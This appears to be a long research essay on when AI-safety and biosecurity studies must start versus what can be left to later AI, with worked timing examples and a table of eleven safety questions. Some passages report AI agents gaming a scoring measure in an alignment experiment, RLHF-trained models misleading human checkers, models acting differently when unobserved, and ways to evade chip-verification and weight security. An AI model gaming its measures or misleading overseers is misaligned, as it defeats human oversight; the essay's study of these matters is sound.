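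The parties who must act on a result could shorten the argument over what to do by agreeing in advance on a trigger, a rule that ties a particular finding to a particular action. They would settle which measurement counts, what value it must reach, who declares that it has done so, and what happens next. They may find it easier to agree before the result is known, when nobody is sure whom it will hurt.

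But a badly chosen trigger can fail. Suppose that before Active Site's trial, a government had promised to tighten safeguards if 25% of beginners with AI completed the laboratory tasks. Only 6.6% succeeded without AI, so AI could have tripled the success rate without setting off the trigger. A rule based on the ratio of the two groups' success rates would have avoided this, but with so few successes, chance alone could set it off. The parties therefore also need to specify the trial's size and a date for reviewing the rule.

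A trigger can also delay a duty until people have what they need to comply with it. The European Commission proposed that the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems should begin a set time after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. Companies would have had usable standards before the duties applied, but would not have known the exact date in advance. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, so if the standards are late again, either lawmakers will have to change the law again or the duties will apply without the standards.

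Some preparation is useful whatever the result is. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building AI tools for decision-makers early, removing rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use advanced AI, and teaching people about the likely problems so that they need less time to catch up. An agency can train a few people to read uplift studies before it receives any. It can also approve a class of AI systems for confidential work and quickly test each new version, because a single approved model may be obsolete before anyone needs it.

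Lean's developers had prepared in this way before the Riemann proof appeared. Some people worried that AI might exploit a bug in a proof checker instead of writing a real proof. The programmer Joachim Breitner used part of a sabbatical to explore experimental ideas and created a checker that came with a proof of its own reliability. It became part of Lean's standard release in October. When the Riemann proof came out, people rushing to check it turned to Breitner's program, as he recounts in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026).

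Agencies can rehearse decisions as well. Staff might receive an invented trial result on a Monday and have until Friday to draft an order restricting a model. They may discover that nobody on duty has the authority to sign it, or that the law gives the company three weeks to reply. AI can write the scenario and play the company, but the officials who would make the real decision have to take part, and they have little time to spare. If the agency records how long each step takes, it will also know how many weeks before a decision it needs a study's results.

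## Deciding what to start now and what to leave to later AI

An agency that knows how long it takes to act on a result can work out when a study has to begin:

latest start date = decision date − study duration − uptake time

Suppose a government will have to decide whether companies may sell AI companions to teenagers. The study it needs takes 24 months: five for design and analysis, six for approval and recruitment, and 13 for following users. Uptake takes another nine months, so the study has to begin at least 33 months before the decision. Nobody knows when the decision will come, because it depends on elections and what companies release. The government's advisers guess that it has a 25% chance of coming in 24 months, 50% in 48 months and 25% in 72 months.

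If the study starts today, the government can use it from month 33, so it has a 75% chance of informing the decision. To inform a decision 24 months from now, the study would have had to start nine months ago. It can start as late as month 15 for a decision in month 48, and as late as month 39 for one in month 72.

The team could instead wait 24 months for better AI that would save four months of design and analysis. The study would then be ready in month 53, 20 months later than if the team started now. That would be in time only for a decision in month 72, so the chance of informing the decision would fall to 25%.

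| Start | AI | Study duration | Ready for use | Chance of informing the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | today's | 24 months | month 33 | 75% |
| Month 15 | today's | 24 months | month 48 | 75% |
| Month 16 | today's | 24 months | month 49 | 25% |
| Month 19 | better AI, if it comes early | 20 months | month 48 | 75% |
| Month 24 | better AI | 20 months | month 53 | 25% |

Starting in month 15 looks as good as starting today, but it leaves no spare time if the ethics committee is slow. The sudden drop in the chance a month later comes from assuming only three possible decision dates. If the decision were equally likely at any time between months 24 and 72, starting today would give an 81% chance and waiting 24 months a 40% chance, so each month of delay would lower the chance by about two percentage points.

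Better AI might also speed up uptake, but it would have to cut uptake from nine months to four for a 24-month wait to do as well as starting today.

### Planning for a range of dates

Many decisions about AI depend on when it becomes powerful enough to transform society, and forecasts of that date vary widely. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should plan for the whole range. He cites a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting powerful AI soon. The forecast's median date for AI that matches top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks was 2030, but it gave a 10% chance that such AI would arrive within a year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years.

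The same forecast gives a 28% chance for the current US presidential term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. By these figures, a planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

Ord applies this to his own work. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at 20%, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have if he were sure of having enough time. Someone who puts the chance at 50% should expect such a project to keep half its value. It may still be better than the alternatives, because a person's best project is often several times as valuable as their second best.

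Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighting each possible date for the full automation of AI research by its probability and by how much the work would help if that date were right. It suggests that researchers who can start immediately may do the most good if full automation comes by 2027. Funders may do more if it comes around 2035, because large new projects take years to build up.

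### When the early study asks the wrong question

A study that starts early may be about the wrong thing. By the time the government decides about AI companions, teenagers might use them mainly through glasses or toys, and a study of text messages might be useless. If q is the chance of such a mistake, starting today has a 0.75 × (1 − q) chance of giving the government a useful answer. If a later study would certainly be about the right thing, waiting has a 0.25 chance. Waiting is then better when q is above two thirds.

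That threshold depends on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Waiting wins if the early study's chance of asking the wrong question is above |
|---|---|
| The original example | 67% |
| The later study also has a 25% chance of asking the wrong question | 75% |
| The decision is equally likely at any time from month 24 to month 72 | 51% |
| A decision in month 72 matters three times as much as an earlier one | 40% |

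All four rows assume the team can afford only one study. If it can afford two, it can start one now and run a second in month 24 if the question turns out to be wrong. Starting early then costs only money. The early study adds a chance of 0.5 × (1 − q) of informing a decision in month 48. Even at q = 2/3 that is one chance in six, which may be worth the price of a study if the decision is important enough.

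Ord called the general problem nearsightedness in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project about existential risks, those that could destroy humanity's future. Someone might spend ten years on one way of making AI safe, only to find that another approach mattered more or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. For reasons like these, he thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

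But Ord also gave four reasons to act early. Changing course helps more the sooner it happens, skills and better organisation are useful for longer if they come early, and early work can attract people and money. He thought an hour spent building a movement might bring in a hundred hours of work later. The fourth reason, which he was least sure about, was serial depth, where each stage of a project has to wait for the one before. The business examples he knew suggested starting a couple of years early at most, far less than Soares's 25-year pieces of theory would need.

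Ord concluded in 2014 that it was best to build general resources first and leave most research on specific risks for later decades. The median expert in a survey he used gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. In 2026, his own median for transformative AI, a somewhat different threshold, was 2038. The expected date has hardly moved, but about half the time has passed, so by his reasoning research on specific risks is now worth much more than it was in 2014.

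Nearsightedness is also a smaller problem for data that researchers can use to answer many questions. A record of how teenagers sleep, study and spend time with friends would be useful whether they later talk to AI through phones or glasses, unlike a narrow questionnaire about one company's app. When q is high, a team can collect the broad record now and leave the narrow questions until it knows more.

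### Waiting for faster tools

People have calculated the value of waiting for better technology before. In 1999 Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, considered a scientist with a fixed budget for a computer and a long calculation to run. They assumed that the speed available for a given price doubled every 18 months. If the calculation would take N months on today's machine and the scientist waits s months before buying one, it finishes after

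s + N × 2^(−s/18) months

Waiting makes a calculation finish earlier only if it would take more than 18/ln 2 months, or about 26, if started now. A 41-month calculation finishes about three months sooner if the scientist waits a year before starting. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, analysed a similar choice for voyagers to Barnard's Star, who might set out and then be overtaken by a faster ship that left later.

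If AI's speed at research doubled every six months, the threshold would fall to under nine months. A design job that takes today's AI a year would then finish soonest if the team waited about three months before starting, but the wait would save only half a month.

The order of the steps matters more. Suppose a study needs 16 months of observation, followed by an analysis that would take today's AI 12 months. If the team starts observing now, it will begin the analysis in month 16, when AI is about six times as fast, and finish it in under two months. If the team waits until month 16 to start observing, the study will finish about 14 months later than if it had started now, even though AI will be faster still by the time the analysis begins.

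The calculation also assumes that the scientist must keep the same computer until the end. A research team can usually switch to a new model partway through, so starting early seldom delays the finish. The better reasons to wait are that the same work will be cheaper later and that the researchers have something more urgent to do.

### Where deferral fails

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, agrees that people should leave some problems to later AI. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, for example, a slow manual search for new drugs today will help only until the better method arrives. The paper objects to the broader argument that people can leave everything to later AI because a trustworthy superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, will eventually solve whatever is left.

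Some challenges come too early to leave to later AI. For example, a group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country. A more capable AI might later find a way to restore the balance of power, but the group would control that AI too. The decision date falls before the more capable AI arrives, so its help would come too late, however good it was.

In other cases the chance to influence a problem comes long before the problem itself. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms may affect how large their drone armies become. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expected major agreements on the use of outer space by about 2027. The last significant one stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. A study of space law finished in 2030 might therefore have no chance to influence a major agreement for decades, even if nobody mines an asteroid before 2040.

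Uncertainty about who will win the race to superintelligence can also make a deal possible for a limited time. Before anyone has superintelligence, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resources it brings to a 20% chance of getting all of them. Once one country has it, that country has little reason to share. If a team waits for better AI to draft an ideal treaty, one side may no longer want to sign it.

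Time lags are another reason to start some work now. Countries can take years to negotiate a treaty or set up an institution, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that superintelligence would necessarily make this much faster. Politicians and company leaders often hold their posts for years, so the people who will make decisions in 2029 may take office in 2027. They also need time to learn the background, and may not be able to catch up once events speed up.

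Sometimes people can postpone the decision that research is meant to inform. Postponing it by a year lets the studies start up to a year later. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, which would leave time to think with better AI. But negotiations for the agreement would have to begin early.

### Working just in time

AI strategy research asks how people should handle the arrival of advanced AI. It consists mostly of reading, argument and forecasting, so later AI may be able to do much of it. *Which questions can't we punt?*, which Lizka Vaintrob posted in February 2026, proposes prioritising questions that people must answer before that help arrives, even when later questions matter more.

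The essay puts the end of this early period a month or two after the world's capacity for strategy research reaches 100 times its present level. Its guess is that this will take about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. Work done now that helps only after that point adds very little, because so much other work will be available by then. Researchers should therefore assume that a question about the later stages can wait unless someone gives a reason it can't. For example, they could leave the question of how to divide up galaxies for later and study now which early choices will be hard to reverse.

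The essay recommends giving most questions a quick first answer now, in case the judgement that they can wait is wrong. It also recommends asking when each problem will arise, since the whole approach depends on that. It makes an exception to deferral for some basic conceptual questions, which may take so much serial time that people have to start on them now.

Ord wrote the leading reply. He accepted the argument for questions that are certain to receive over 100 times as much work later, but doubted that anyone could be so certain. Let p be the chance that this later work happens in time. If it does, work today is worth about a hundredth of its usual value V. If it doesn't, today's work keeps all its value. On average it is worth

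V × [(1 − p) + p/100]

This is about half of V at p = 50% and about a ninth at p = 90%. Ord concluded that the prospect of later AI work should be a factor in choosing a project but not a reason to rule one out. The best project on a late question may be more than twice as valuable as the best project on an early one, and would then still be the better choice at p = 50%.

He also worked out how a whole community should divide its effort. He assumed logarithmic returns, which means that one more hour adds value in inverse proportion to the hours already spent. On that assumption, a community that spends $10 million on a question nobody will take up later should spend $5 million on an equally important question with p at 50%, and $1 million on one with p at 90%, which is still considerably more than a quick first answer would cost.

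Ord noted that he had simplified by assuming either overwhelming help from AI or none. To add a middle case, suppose there is a 50% chance of 100 times as much later work as people have done so far, a 25% chance of three times as much and a 25% chance of none. With logarithmic returns, and if early and late work are interchangeable, an extra hour today is worth about 32% of its usual value. The chance of modest help therefore also lowers the value of work today, though by much less than the chance of overwhelming help does.

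Owen Cotton-Barratt, defending the essay, agreed with the mathematics but not with treating the result as a simple discount. Cotton-Barratt argued that today's work on a late question pays off mainly if AI help fails to arrive, so researchers should picture that world and ask what would be useful in it. That world would probably be worse, but Cotton-Barratt was unsure whether people today have more influence over it. They might achieve more by making the help likelier to arrive. Ord agreed with both points and thought a researcher could apply the first by planning each project as if no AI advice would come in time.

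They disagreed more about how high p can be. Cotton-Barratt thought it could easily exceed 90% for some questions. He compared them to strategy for outer space, since people before the industrial revolution could have predicted that humanity would get much better at thinking before anyone reached the moon. Ord thought few questions deserve so much confidence. Outside researchers might not have access to the best AI, people might need an answer early so that others have time to accept it, or AI might become good at engineering long before it becomes good at philosophy.

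The disagreement matters a lot because raising p from 90% to 99% cuts the value of early work from about a ninth to a fiftieth. Events in 2026 give Ord's doubts some support. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and AI has advanced much faster on precisely stated mathematics than anyone has shown it to advance on conceptual work. A p above 90% seems reasonable for a well-defined question that nobody needs answered for ten years, but not for a vague one that a government may face in three years.

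Another reader pointed out that strategy is almost entirely thinking, while delays are built into other preparations, such as monitoring for new diseases, building defences against them and forming political coalitions. Waiting to start these can be dangerous if later events move fast.

The same distinction applies within a single study. There may be a 90% chance that later AI will analyse the data on teenagers and their AI companions far better than anyone could now. But no later AI can observe how teenagers behaved in 2027 if nobody recorded it. Ord's discount should apply to the analysis but hardly at all to the observations.

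### Whether early work multiplies later work

The discussion so far has assumed that early and late work add together. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (Gietelink Oldenziel, 2025) contrasts this with a multiplicative model, in which people direct AI researchers and judge their output, so people who understand a problem better get more out of every AI. Suppose human work counts for 1 and AI work for 100. If people do 10% more, the sum rises by only 0.1%, from 101 to 101.1, but the product rises by 10%, from 100 to 110.

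In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nesov (2025) makes a related case for starting on theories that people have no hope of finishing themselves. A half-developed theory lets them tell a future AI what to work on and rely less on the AI's own judgement. A reader of Vaintrob's essay compared this to hiring, which is easier for jobs the employer knows how to do.

Critics of both posts doubted that the multiplier would be large. One replied to Gietelink Oldenziel that human supervision would not remain the bottleneck for long, and that better methods of checking AI work would help with every problem at once. A critic of Nesov guessed that a short deadline reduces the value of long-term theory about tenfold, and warned that a mistaken theory could mislead AI researchers. Others noted that AI companies might never have their AI work on a theory that their leaders did not respect.

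An Anthropic experiment on weak-to-strong supervision gives some evidence. In this setup, a weaker model trains a stronger one, much as people might one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. The score runs from 0, where the stronger model does no better than the weaker one, to 1, where it reaches its full ability. *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two human researchers spent seven days on four promising methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. After five more days, a team of Claude agents reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

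The agents needed little direction. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that each of the nine started with a deliberately vague suggestion. But people had already defined the problem, decided how to measure success, and set up a server to score the agents' results. Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good measures of success. In a follow-up, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude trained models to do better on public tests that researchers had already built for faults such as deception and flattery.

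This suggests that leaving later AI a good measure is more valuable than leaving it a half-finished solution. It also shows the danger of a poor measure, since the agents found ways to raise their score without doing the intended task. According to The Decoder's headline, the results also vanished in production. If the score is misleading, a thousand AI researchers will reach the wrong answer faster than two people would.

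The experiment did not measure the multiplier, because every team of agents worked with the earlier human contributions. Someone could test for it cheaply by giving identical teams the same problem and only some of them a half-finished human theory. If the theory made no difference, researchers could spend less time on unfinished theories and more on measures.

The case for a multiplier is clearest when data takes a long time to collect. One reader of Nesov's post noted that most research on ageing consists of recording very slow processes, so more years of records will make it easier for AI to take over the research.

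### A procedure for choosing

A team or funder can use these arguments in the following order.

1. Name the decision that the study should inform, the person or body that will make it, and its possible dates with a rough probability for each. If no plausible result would change the decision, drop the study.
2. Split the study into work that AI could do later and steps that need people or the passage of time. Calculate its duration with the AI that should be available, add the time for uptake and find the latest start date for each possible decision.
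3. Compare starting now with waiting. For each option, multiply the chance of being in time by the chance of asking the right question, giving more weight to the dates when the answer would matter most.
4. Apply Ord's discount to the work that AI could do later, but not to observations that nobody could make afterwards.
5. Compare the result with the best other use of the same people and money. If the full study wins, start it now and leave as much of the analysis as possible until the end.
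6. If waiting wins, look for cheap steps that would keep the option open. Set a date to reconsider, well before the next latest start date.

The team can choose the cheap steps by asking what more money could not buy later. It might record how a few hundred teenagers live before they have AI companions, and get permission to contact them again. It can also do whatever would otherwise delay the study once it begins, such as getting the plan approved, finding schools willing to take part and agreeing on what to measure.

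In the example, these steps can make waiting workable. Suppose the team uses the 24 months before the better AI arrives to complete the six months of approval and recruitment. The AI then saves another four months, so the remaining study takes 14 months instead of 24. With nine months for uptake, the government can use the result from month 47, and the chance that it informs the government's decision returns to 75%. The team also has those two years to check whether it is asking the right question.

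The plan has only one month to spare. Teenagers on the waiting list will grow too old and the team will have to replace them. The ethics committee may also want to review the study again if the companions have changed, and a two-month review would make the result too late for a decision in month 48. The team should ask the committee now which changes would require a new review.

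## Safety questions sorted by how early they must start

Governments and AI companies face many decisions like the one about AI companions. The table applies the same method to eleven AI safety questions and lists those that must start earliest near the top. Each time floor assumes that AI does its share of the work instantly. "Published" marks a figure from research on the subject, and "estimate" marks a rough guess, usually based on the length of earlier trials.

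| Question | Decision | What AI cannot hurry | Time floor | Uptake | What to begin now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do AI companions harm their users, especially children? | Age limits and design rules | Living with the product, growing up | 2 years for dependence, 6 for childhood (estimates) | 9–24 months (estimate) | Records of children who do not yet use AI |
| Is far-UVC light safe for people who spend years under it? | Whether to fit lamps in schools and offices | Exposure of eyes and skin | 2 years for common problems, decades for cancer (estimates) | 1–2 years (estimate) | Eye and skin examinations where lamps already hang |
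| How can countries check that others keep an AI agreement? | Whether to sign one | Making and installing hardware both sides trust | 1–3 years for added devices, 2–5 for new chips (published) | Years of negotiation, partly in parallel (estimate) | Prototypes and a register of chips |
| How can a company stop a state from stealing its models? | Where to train and run the most dangerous models | Building sites, designing chips, vetting staff | 2–3 years (published) | 6 months (published goal) | Shielded sites and orders for safer chips |
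| Do people who oversee AI lose the skill to catch its mistakes? | How to train overseers | Months of ordinary work | 1–2 years (estimate) | 6–12 months (estimate) | Tests of overseers working without AI |
| How much does AI help beginners misuse biology? | Safeguards for a new model | Beginners' time in the laboratory | 4–9 months (estimate) | Weeks for a company, a year for a government (estimates) | A waiting list and a baseline without AI |
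| Can people judge AI arguments on subjects they don't know? | Which AI advice to accept | People's reading and thinking | 1–3 months per round (estimate) | 3–6 months (estimate) | Questions whose answers will come out later |
| When will an AI system keep accepting correction? | Whether to release it | Perhaps long sequential thought | Disputed, from months to decades | A month or more (estimate) | Definitions and tests |
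| What do people owe AI systems? | Rules for creating and treating them | Public agreement | Disputed | Years (estimate) | Cheap rules that people can reverse |
| How do current models behave, and why? | Changes to the next model | Training runs | Days to months (estimate) | Weeks (estimate) | Good measures and copies of old models |
| How should countries divide resources in deep space? | A settlement treaty | Negotiation | Almost none for the analysis (estimate) | Years (estimate) | Very little |

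Suppose the decisions all fall at the end of 2029, three years from now. A two-year study of AI companions with nine months for uptake has to start by March 2027, and a two-year study of far-UVC with a year for uptake has to start this month. An uplift trial for a government could wait until early 2028, but AI companies release new models every few months, and each release needs its own decision.

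### Children and human overseers

A six-year study of childhood cannot finish by 2029, so governments will have to set rules for children's AI companions on partial evidence. If the rules have a review date, governments can revise them using the six-year results.

Overseers present a similar problem on a shorter timescale. A programmer who spends all day reviewing AI code and never writes any may gradually lose the ability to spot errors. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that such a decline could appear within three months, but it doesn't show how far the decline would go.

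A company could test whether its code reviewers lose the ability to find faults without AI. It would plant fifty known faults in some code, ask the reviewers to find them unaided, and repeat the test with new faults every six months for two years. If it also chose half the reviewers at random to spend a day a week writing code by hand, it would learn whether practice protects the skill. There is a precedent in aviation, where the US regulator urged airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly by hand more often. The first test takes one afternoon, but the company has to run it before the reviewers lose the skill.

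### Judging arguments from AI

Overseers will also have to judge AI work on subjects they never learned. Rahman and colleagues tested a version of this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). People with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged whether claims about the disease were true, with help from either one AI adviser or a debate between two AI advisers on opposite sides. Their judgements were about 10% more accurate with the debate, with a gain of about 15% for people with mainstream views and 5% for sceptics. The result is encouraging, but experts already knew whether the claims were true.

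An earlier experiment shows how people can become worse judges of a model's answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to check answers from a model before and after it had the usual training on human approval. The training did not make the model better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers about a long text 24 percentage points more often and its wrong computer programs 18 points more often.

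Such an experiment takes each participant only a few hours, so researchers can repeat it for every important model. Good questions are harder to find. To test advice that goes beyond what any expert knows, researchers need questions that nobody can answer yet but somebody soon will, such as how a trial in progress will turn out. They can collect AI arguments and human judgements about those questions now and score them once the answers are known.

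### Defences against engineered pathogens

If AI helps someone design a new virus, it may also help scientists design a vaccine within days, but testing and making the vaccine would still take months. The first COVID-19 vaccine to pass full trials received emergency authorisation 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine research, wants to cut this to 100 days. Until a vaccine was ready, people would have to rely on defences that work against any airborne virus.

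Far-UVC light is one candidate. Ordinary germicidal ultraviolet light damages eyes and skin, so installers have to keep it away from people, for example by shining it across the top of a room. Far-UVC has a shorter wavelength, usually 222 nanometres. The dead outer layer of skin and the surface of the eye absorb most of it, but viruses are small enough for it to penetrate, so lamps could clean the air while people use the room.

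Far-UVC lamps may disinfect air very well. *Exploring Far-UVC* cites one study in which the lamps had the same effect as replacing a room's air 184 times an hour. US health officials recommend at least five changes an hour, and operating theatres need about 20. But evidence on safety and effectiveness in real buildings is still missing, according to the post.

Some of that evidence takes little time to gather. Chemists can spend a few days measuring how much ozone a lamp produces, and AI can model how air moves through a room. Damage that builds up in people's eyes or skin takes longer to find. In one experiment, hairless mice spent 66 weeks under far-UVC without developing more skin cancer than other mice, but a teacher might spend thirty years under the lamps.

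If researchers followed 3,000 office workers for two years and found no serious eye injuries, the rule of three would put the two-year risk below 0.1%. That would still allow up to a million injuries among a billion people, and the study would not detect harm that appears later.

Trials that test whether the lamps prevent disease also have to wait for people to fall ill. A South Australian trial of conventional ultraviolet lamps in four homes for older people ran from August 2021 to November 2023. The rate of respiratory infection was 9% lower with the lamps, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 23% lower to 9% higher. Including more homes would have made the estimate more precise, but each home would still have had to be studied through at least one winter.

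Funding is another obstacle. Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* explains that no manufacturer wants to pay for expensive clinical research that would help its competitors just as much. Nobody coordinates the academic studies, either. The nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity spent two years preparing a 266-page plan to change this. According to *Exploring Far-UVC*, the plan starts with studies like the early phases of a drug trial, to find doses that are safe and effective in real rooms, and then moves on to long-term trials.

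Pandora Report's *Lighting The Way* (2025), a commentary on the plan, presents far-UVC as a near-term tool. That seems reasonable for emergencies. During a pandemic that killed one in ten of those infected, a hospital could accept a small unknown risk to people's eyes ten years later. For that use, making enough lamps might take the longest, so governments could stockpile them before the long-term results arrive. A school that wants to run the lamps every day for decades has much more reason to wait for those results.

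### Verifying an international AI agreement

Countries may be unwilling to limit their own AI if they cannot tell whether rivals are doing the same. Verification means checking that the parties keep an agreement, for example that nobody is secretly training a model above an agreed size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to do this. Three use hardware: security features inside AI chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with staff.

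The methods that rely on people need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that can choose loyal staff. The hardware methods could eventually give stronger evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until engineers have done much more research, run pilots and tried to break the prototypes.

Timing a chip's replies can already show roughly where it is, but the method needs a tamper-proof chip, which does not yet exist. A server sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and several servers together can locate it roughly. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) points out that a well-resourced attacker could extract the key from a current chip and use it to fake the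 location.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated how long each approach would take to prepare.

| Method | What has to happen first | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Governments grant access | Almost none |
| Software recognises permitted work from measurements such as power use | Inspectors briefly see the code that produces each pattern | Under 2 years, plus time to make the monitors |
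| A secure processor and tamper-proof case on existing chips | Engineers design, test and fit them | 1–3 years |
| New AI chips with stronger security | Factories make them and owners replace most old chips | 2–5 years |
| Chips that can run models but not train them | Engineers design and test them | At least 2 years, plus mass production |

These are rough expert judgements from November 2024, and later work broadly agrees with them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concludes that countries could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they tried seriously. One of its schemes needs simple monitoring hardware in every data centre, plus one more data centre that all sides trust to rerun samples of the work. Building the trusted centre may be the slowest part,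 because each side has to be confident that nobody in the supply chain has hidden a back door in the chips.

AI could speed up the design work and look for weaknesses in the prototypes. Factories would still have to make the hardware, and a government might want its own engineers to take it apart before trusting it.

Delay also makes the task bigger. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed to train a given model by a factor of about three each year. A model that needed 10,000 chips in 2022 would have needed only a little over 1,000 in 2024. Inspectors trying to detect the same model two years later have to watch data centres a ninth of the size, and there are many more of those. They will also have to find every untracked chip sold in the meantime.

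Governments could avoid most of the engineering by letting foreign inspectors into their data centres, but they would have to agree to it first. The United States and the Soviet Union opened talks on intermediate-range missiles in 1981 and signed a treaty in 1987. Inspections began in July 1988, a month after the treaty came into force. If AI talks took as long, even five years of chip development could be finished before they ended. If a frightening accident led to an agreement in six months, governments would have to rely on inspectors and whistleblowers unless they had already developed the hardware.

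Baker and colleagues warn that verification hardware could leak trade secrets or concentrate power, especially if it can also switch chips off. It is therefore better to build small prototypes now and attack them than to fit untested devices everywhere. This work would also be useful without a treaty, because a government could use much of the same equipment to enforce its own laws.

### Data centres that can keep out a state

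A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. RAND (2024) defined five security levels for weights. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged that SL5 was not possible at the time and that parts of it might take years. Some of the experts it consulted thought the measures for level 3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states.

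The SL5 Task Force, a group of engineers and security specialists, has since tried to identify what has to start early. The first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March, covers only measures with long lead times. The task force assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

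One measure physically limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. If the weights fill two terabytes and the connection carries one megabit a second, copying them out takes 185 days, while a page of text still leaves in a fraction of a second. Other measures, such as walls that block radio signals, have to be built in during construction. Chipmakers also need to add security features before they send a design to the factory, so a company that asks for them after the chips go on sale has to wait for a later generation.

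Vetting staff also causes delay. In a talk (*Security*, 2025), Thiergart called US government clearances too slow for the AI industry, which employs many foreign engineers. The draft standard proposes private background checks instead, but leaves open whether they would be good enough without government help.

IFP also judged that the United States was years away from protecting AI against the most capable states, and proposed a two- to three-year national programme. It would begin with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

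The most likely reason to need Security Level 5 (SL5) is an AI system that can do AI research by itself, and OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, companies will probably build such a system before they reach SL5 unless they change course. A company therefore cannot wait for such a system to design the building, but it can leave much of the software work to later AI, including finding flaws and proving that key programs work as intended.

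IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends a standard that starts with today's best practice and tightens in phases. This suits measures a company can add at any time. For measures that take years, RAND advises companies in a hurry to start before they have finished the lower security levels. Critical-path reasoning supports this advice, because a company that perfects its passwords before ordering a shielded building finishes later than one that does both at once.

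The time floor has already fallen for part of the problem. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) presents an SL5 design for sites that only run finished models, and concludes that companies could build them now with proven technology. In exchange, the sites would have limited connections, fixed software and few visitors. The design could protect a model that advises a national security agency, but not the daily work of researchers who are changing the model. Construction would still take time, and RAND recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes.

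### Work that can wait

Experiments on AI models can mostly wait until the results are needed. Researchers can run thousands of conversations overnight to test whether a model behaves differently when given cues that it is unobserved. Training a new model for an experiment may take weeks or months, but the researchers don't have to follow people for years as they age.

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* estimates how much AI could speed up different kinds of AI research. It scores ten areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors, such as how clearly researchers can tell whether they have succeeded. Among the five safety areas, tests for dangerous abilities scored highest at 5.93, followed by methods for controlling untrustworthy AI at 5.78. The average was 5.21 for safety and 6.45 for work that makes AI more capable. Small differences between the scores mean little, because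 the author spent only about a week on the forecast and combined personal ratings with ratings from chatbots.

Even here, some things have to happen now, such as preserving current models. If companies delete their 2026 models, later researchers won't be able to compare newer ones with them. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and other companies could do the same at little cost.

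Detailed plans for sharing out other star systems can wait too, except where countries are about to settle rules for outer space anyway. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also says that nanotechnology and technology that alters people's preferences will probably arrive late, and that preparing for them now has limited value. It still suggests that a few people learn about them, in case they affect earlier problems.

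### Alignment theory and AI welfare

People disagree most about when to start on questions where nobody knows how much future AI will help. Soares wanted alignment theory to start early because he expected it to need decades of consecutive thought. Another reason to start early is that alignment theory has the lowest score, 4.04, of the ten areas in the forecast of research speed-ups, mainly because it depends on new insights and researchers struggle to tell whether they are making progress. If the forecast is right, AI will speed up the work that makes models more powerful before it helps much with the theory of controlling them.

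However, AI solved several old mathematical problems in 2026 far faster than their age suggested. Alignment theory also needs very little computing power, so it could advance quickly once AI became good at it. A critic of the forecast added that the order might reverse. Developers improving an AI that can already do week-long tasks have to wait a week or more to see how well each version does, while many safety questions need only short tasks.

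Based on the scores, human effort would probably help most by giving alignment theory clearer feedback. If its feedback were as clear as that for the software that turns models into agents, its score would rise from 4.04 to 5.82 and its rank from last to sixth. Precise definitions and tests would provide some of that feedback.

The dispute about AI welfare is over what people may owe AI systems if some can suffer. Nobody knows how to tell whether an AI is conscious. People who favour waiting argue that later researchers will understand minds better, and that detailed rules written today may not fit the systems that eventually matter.

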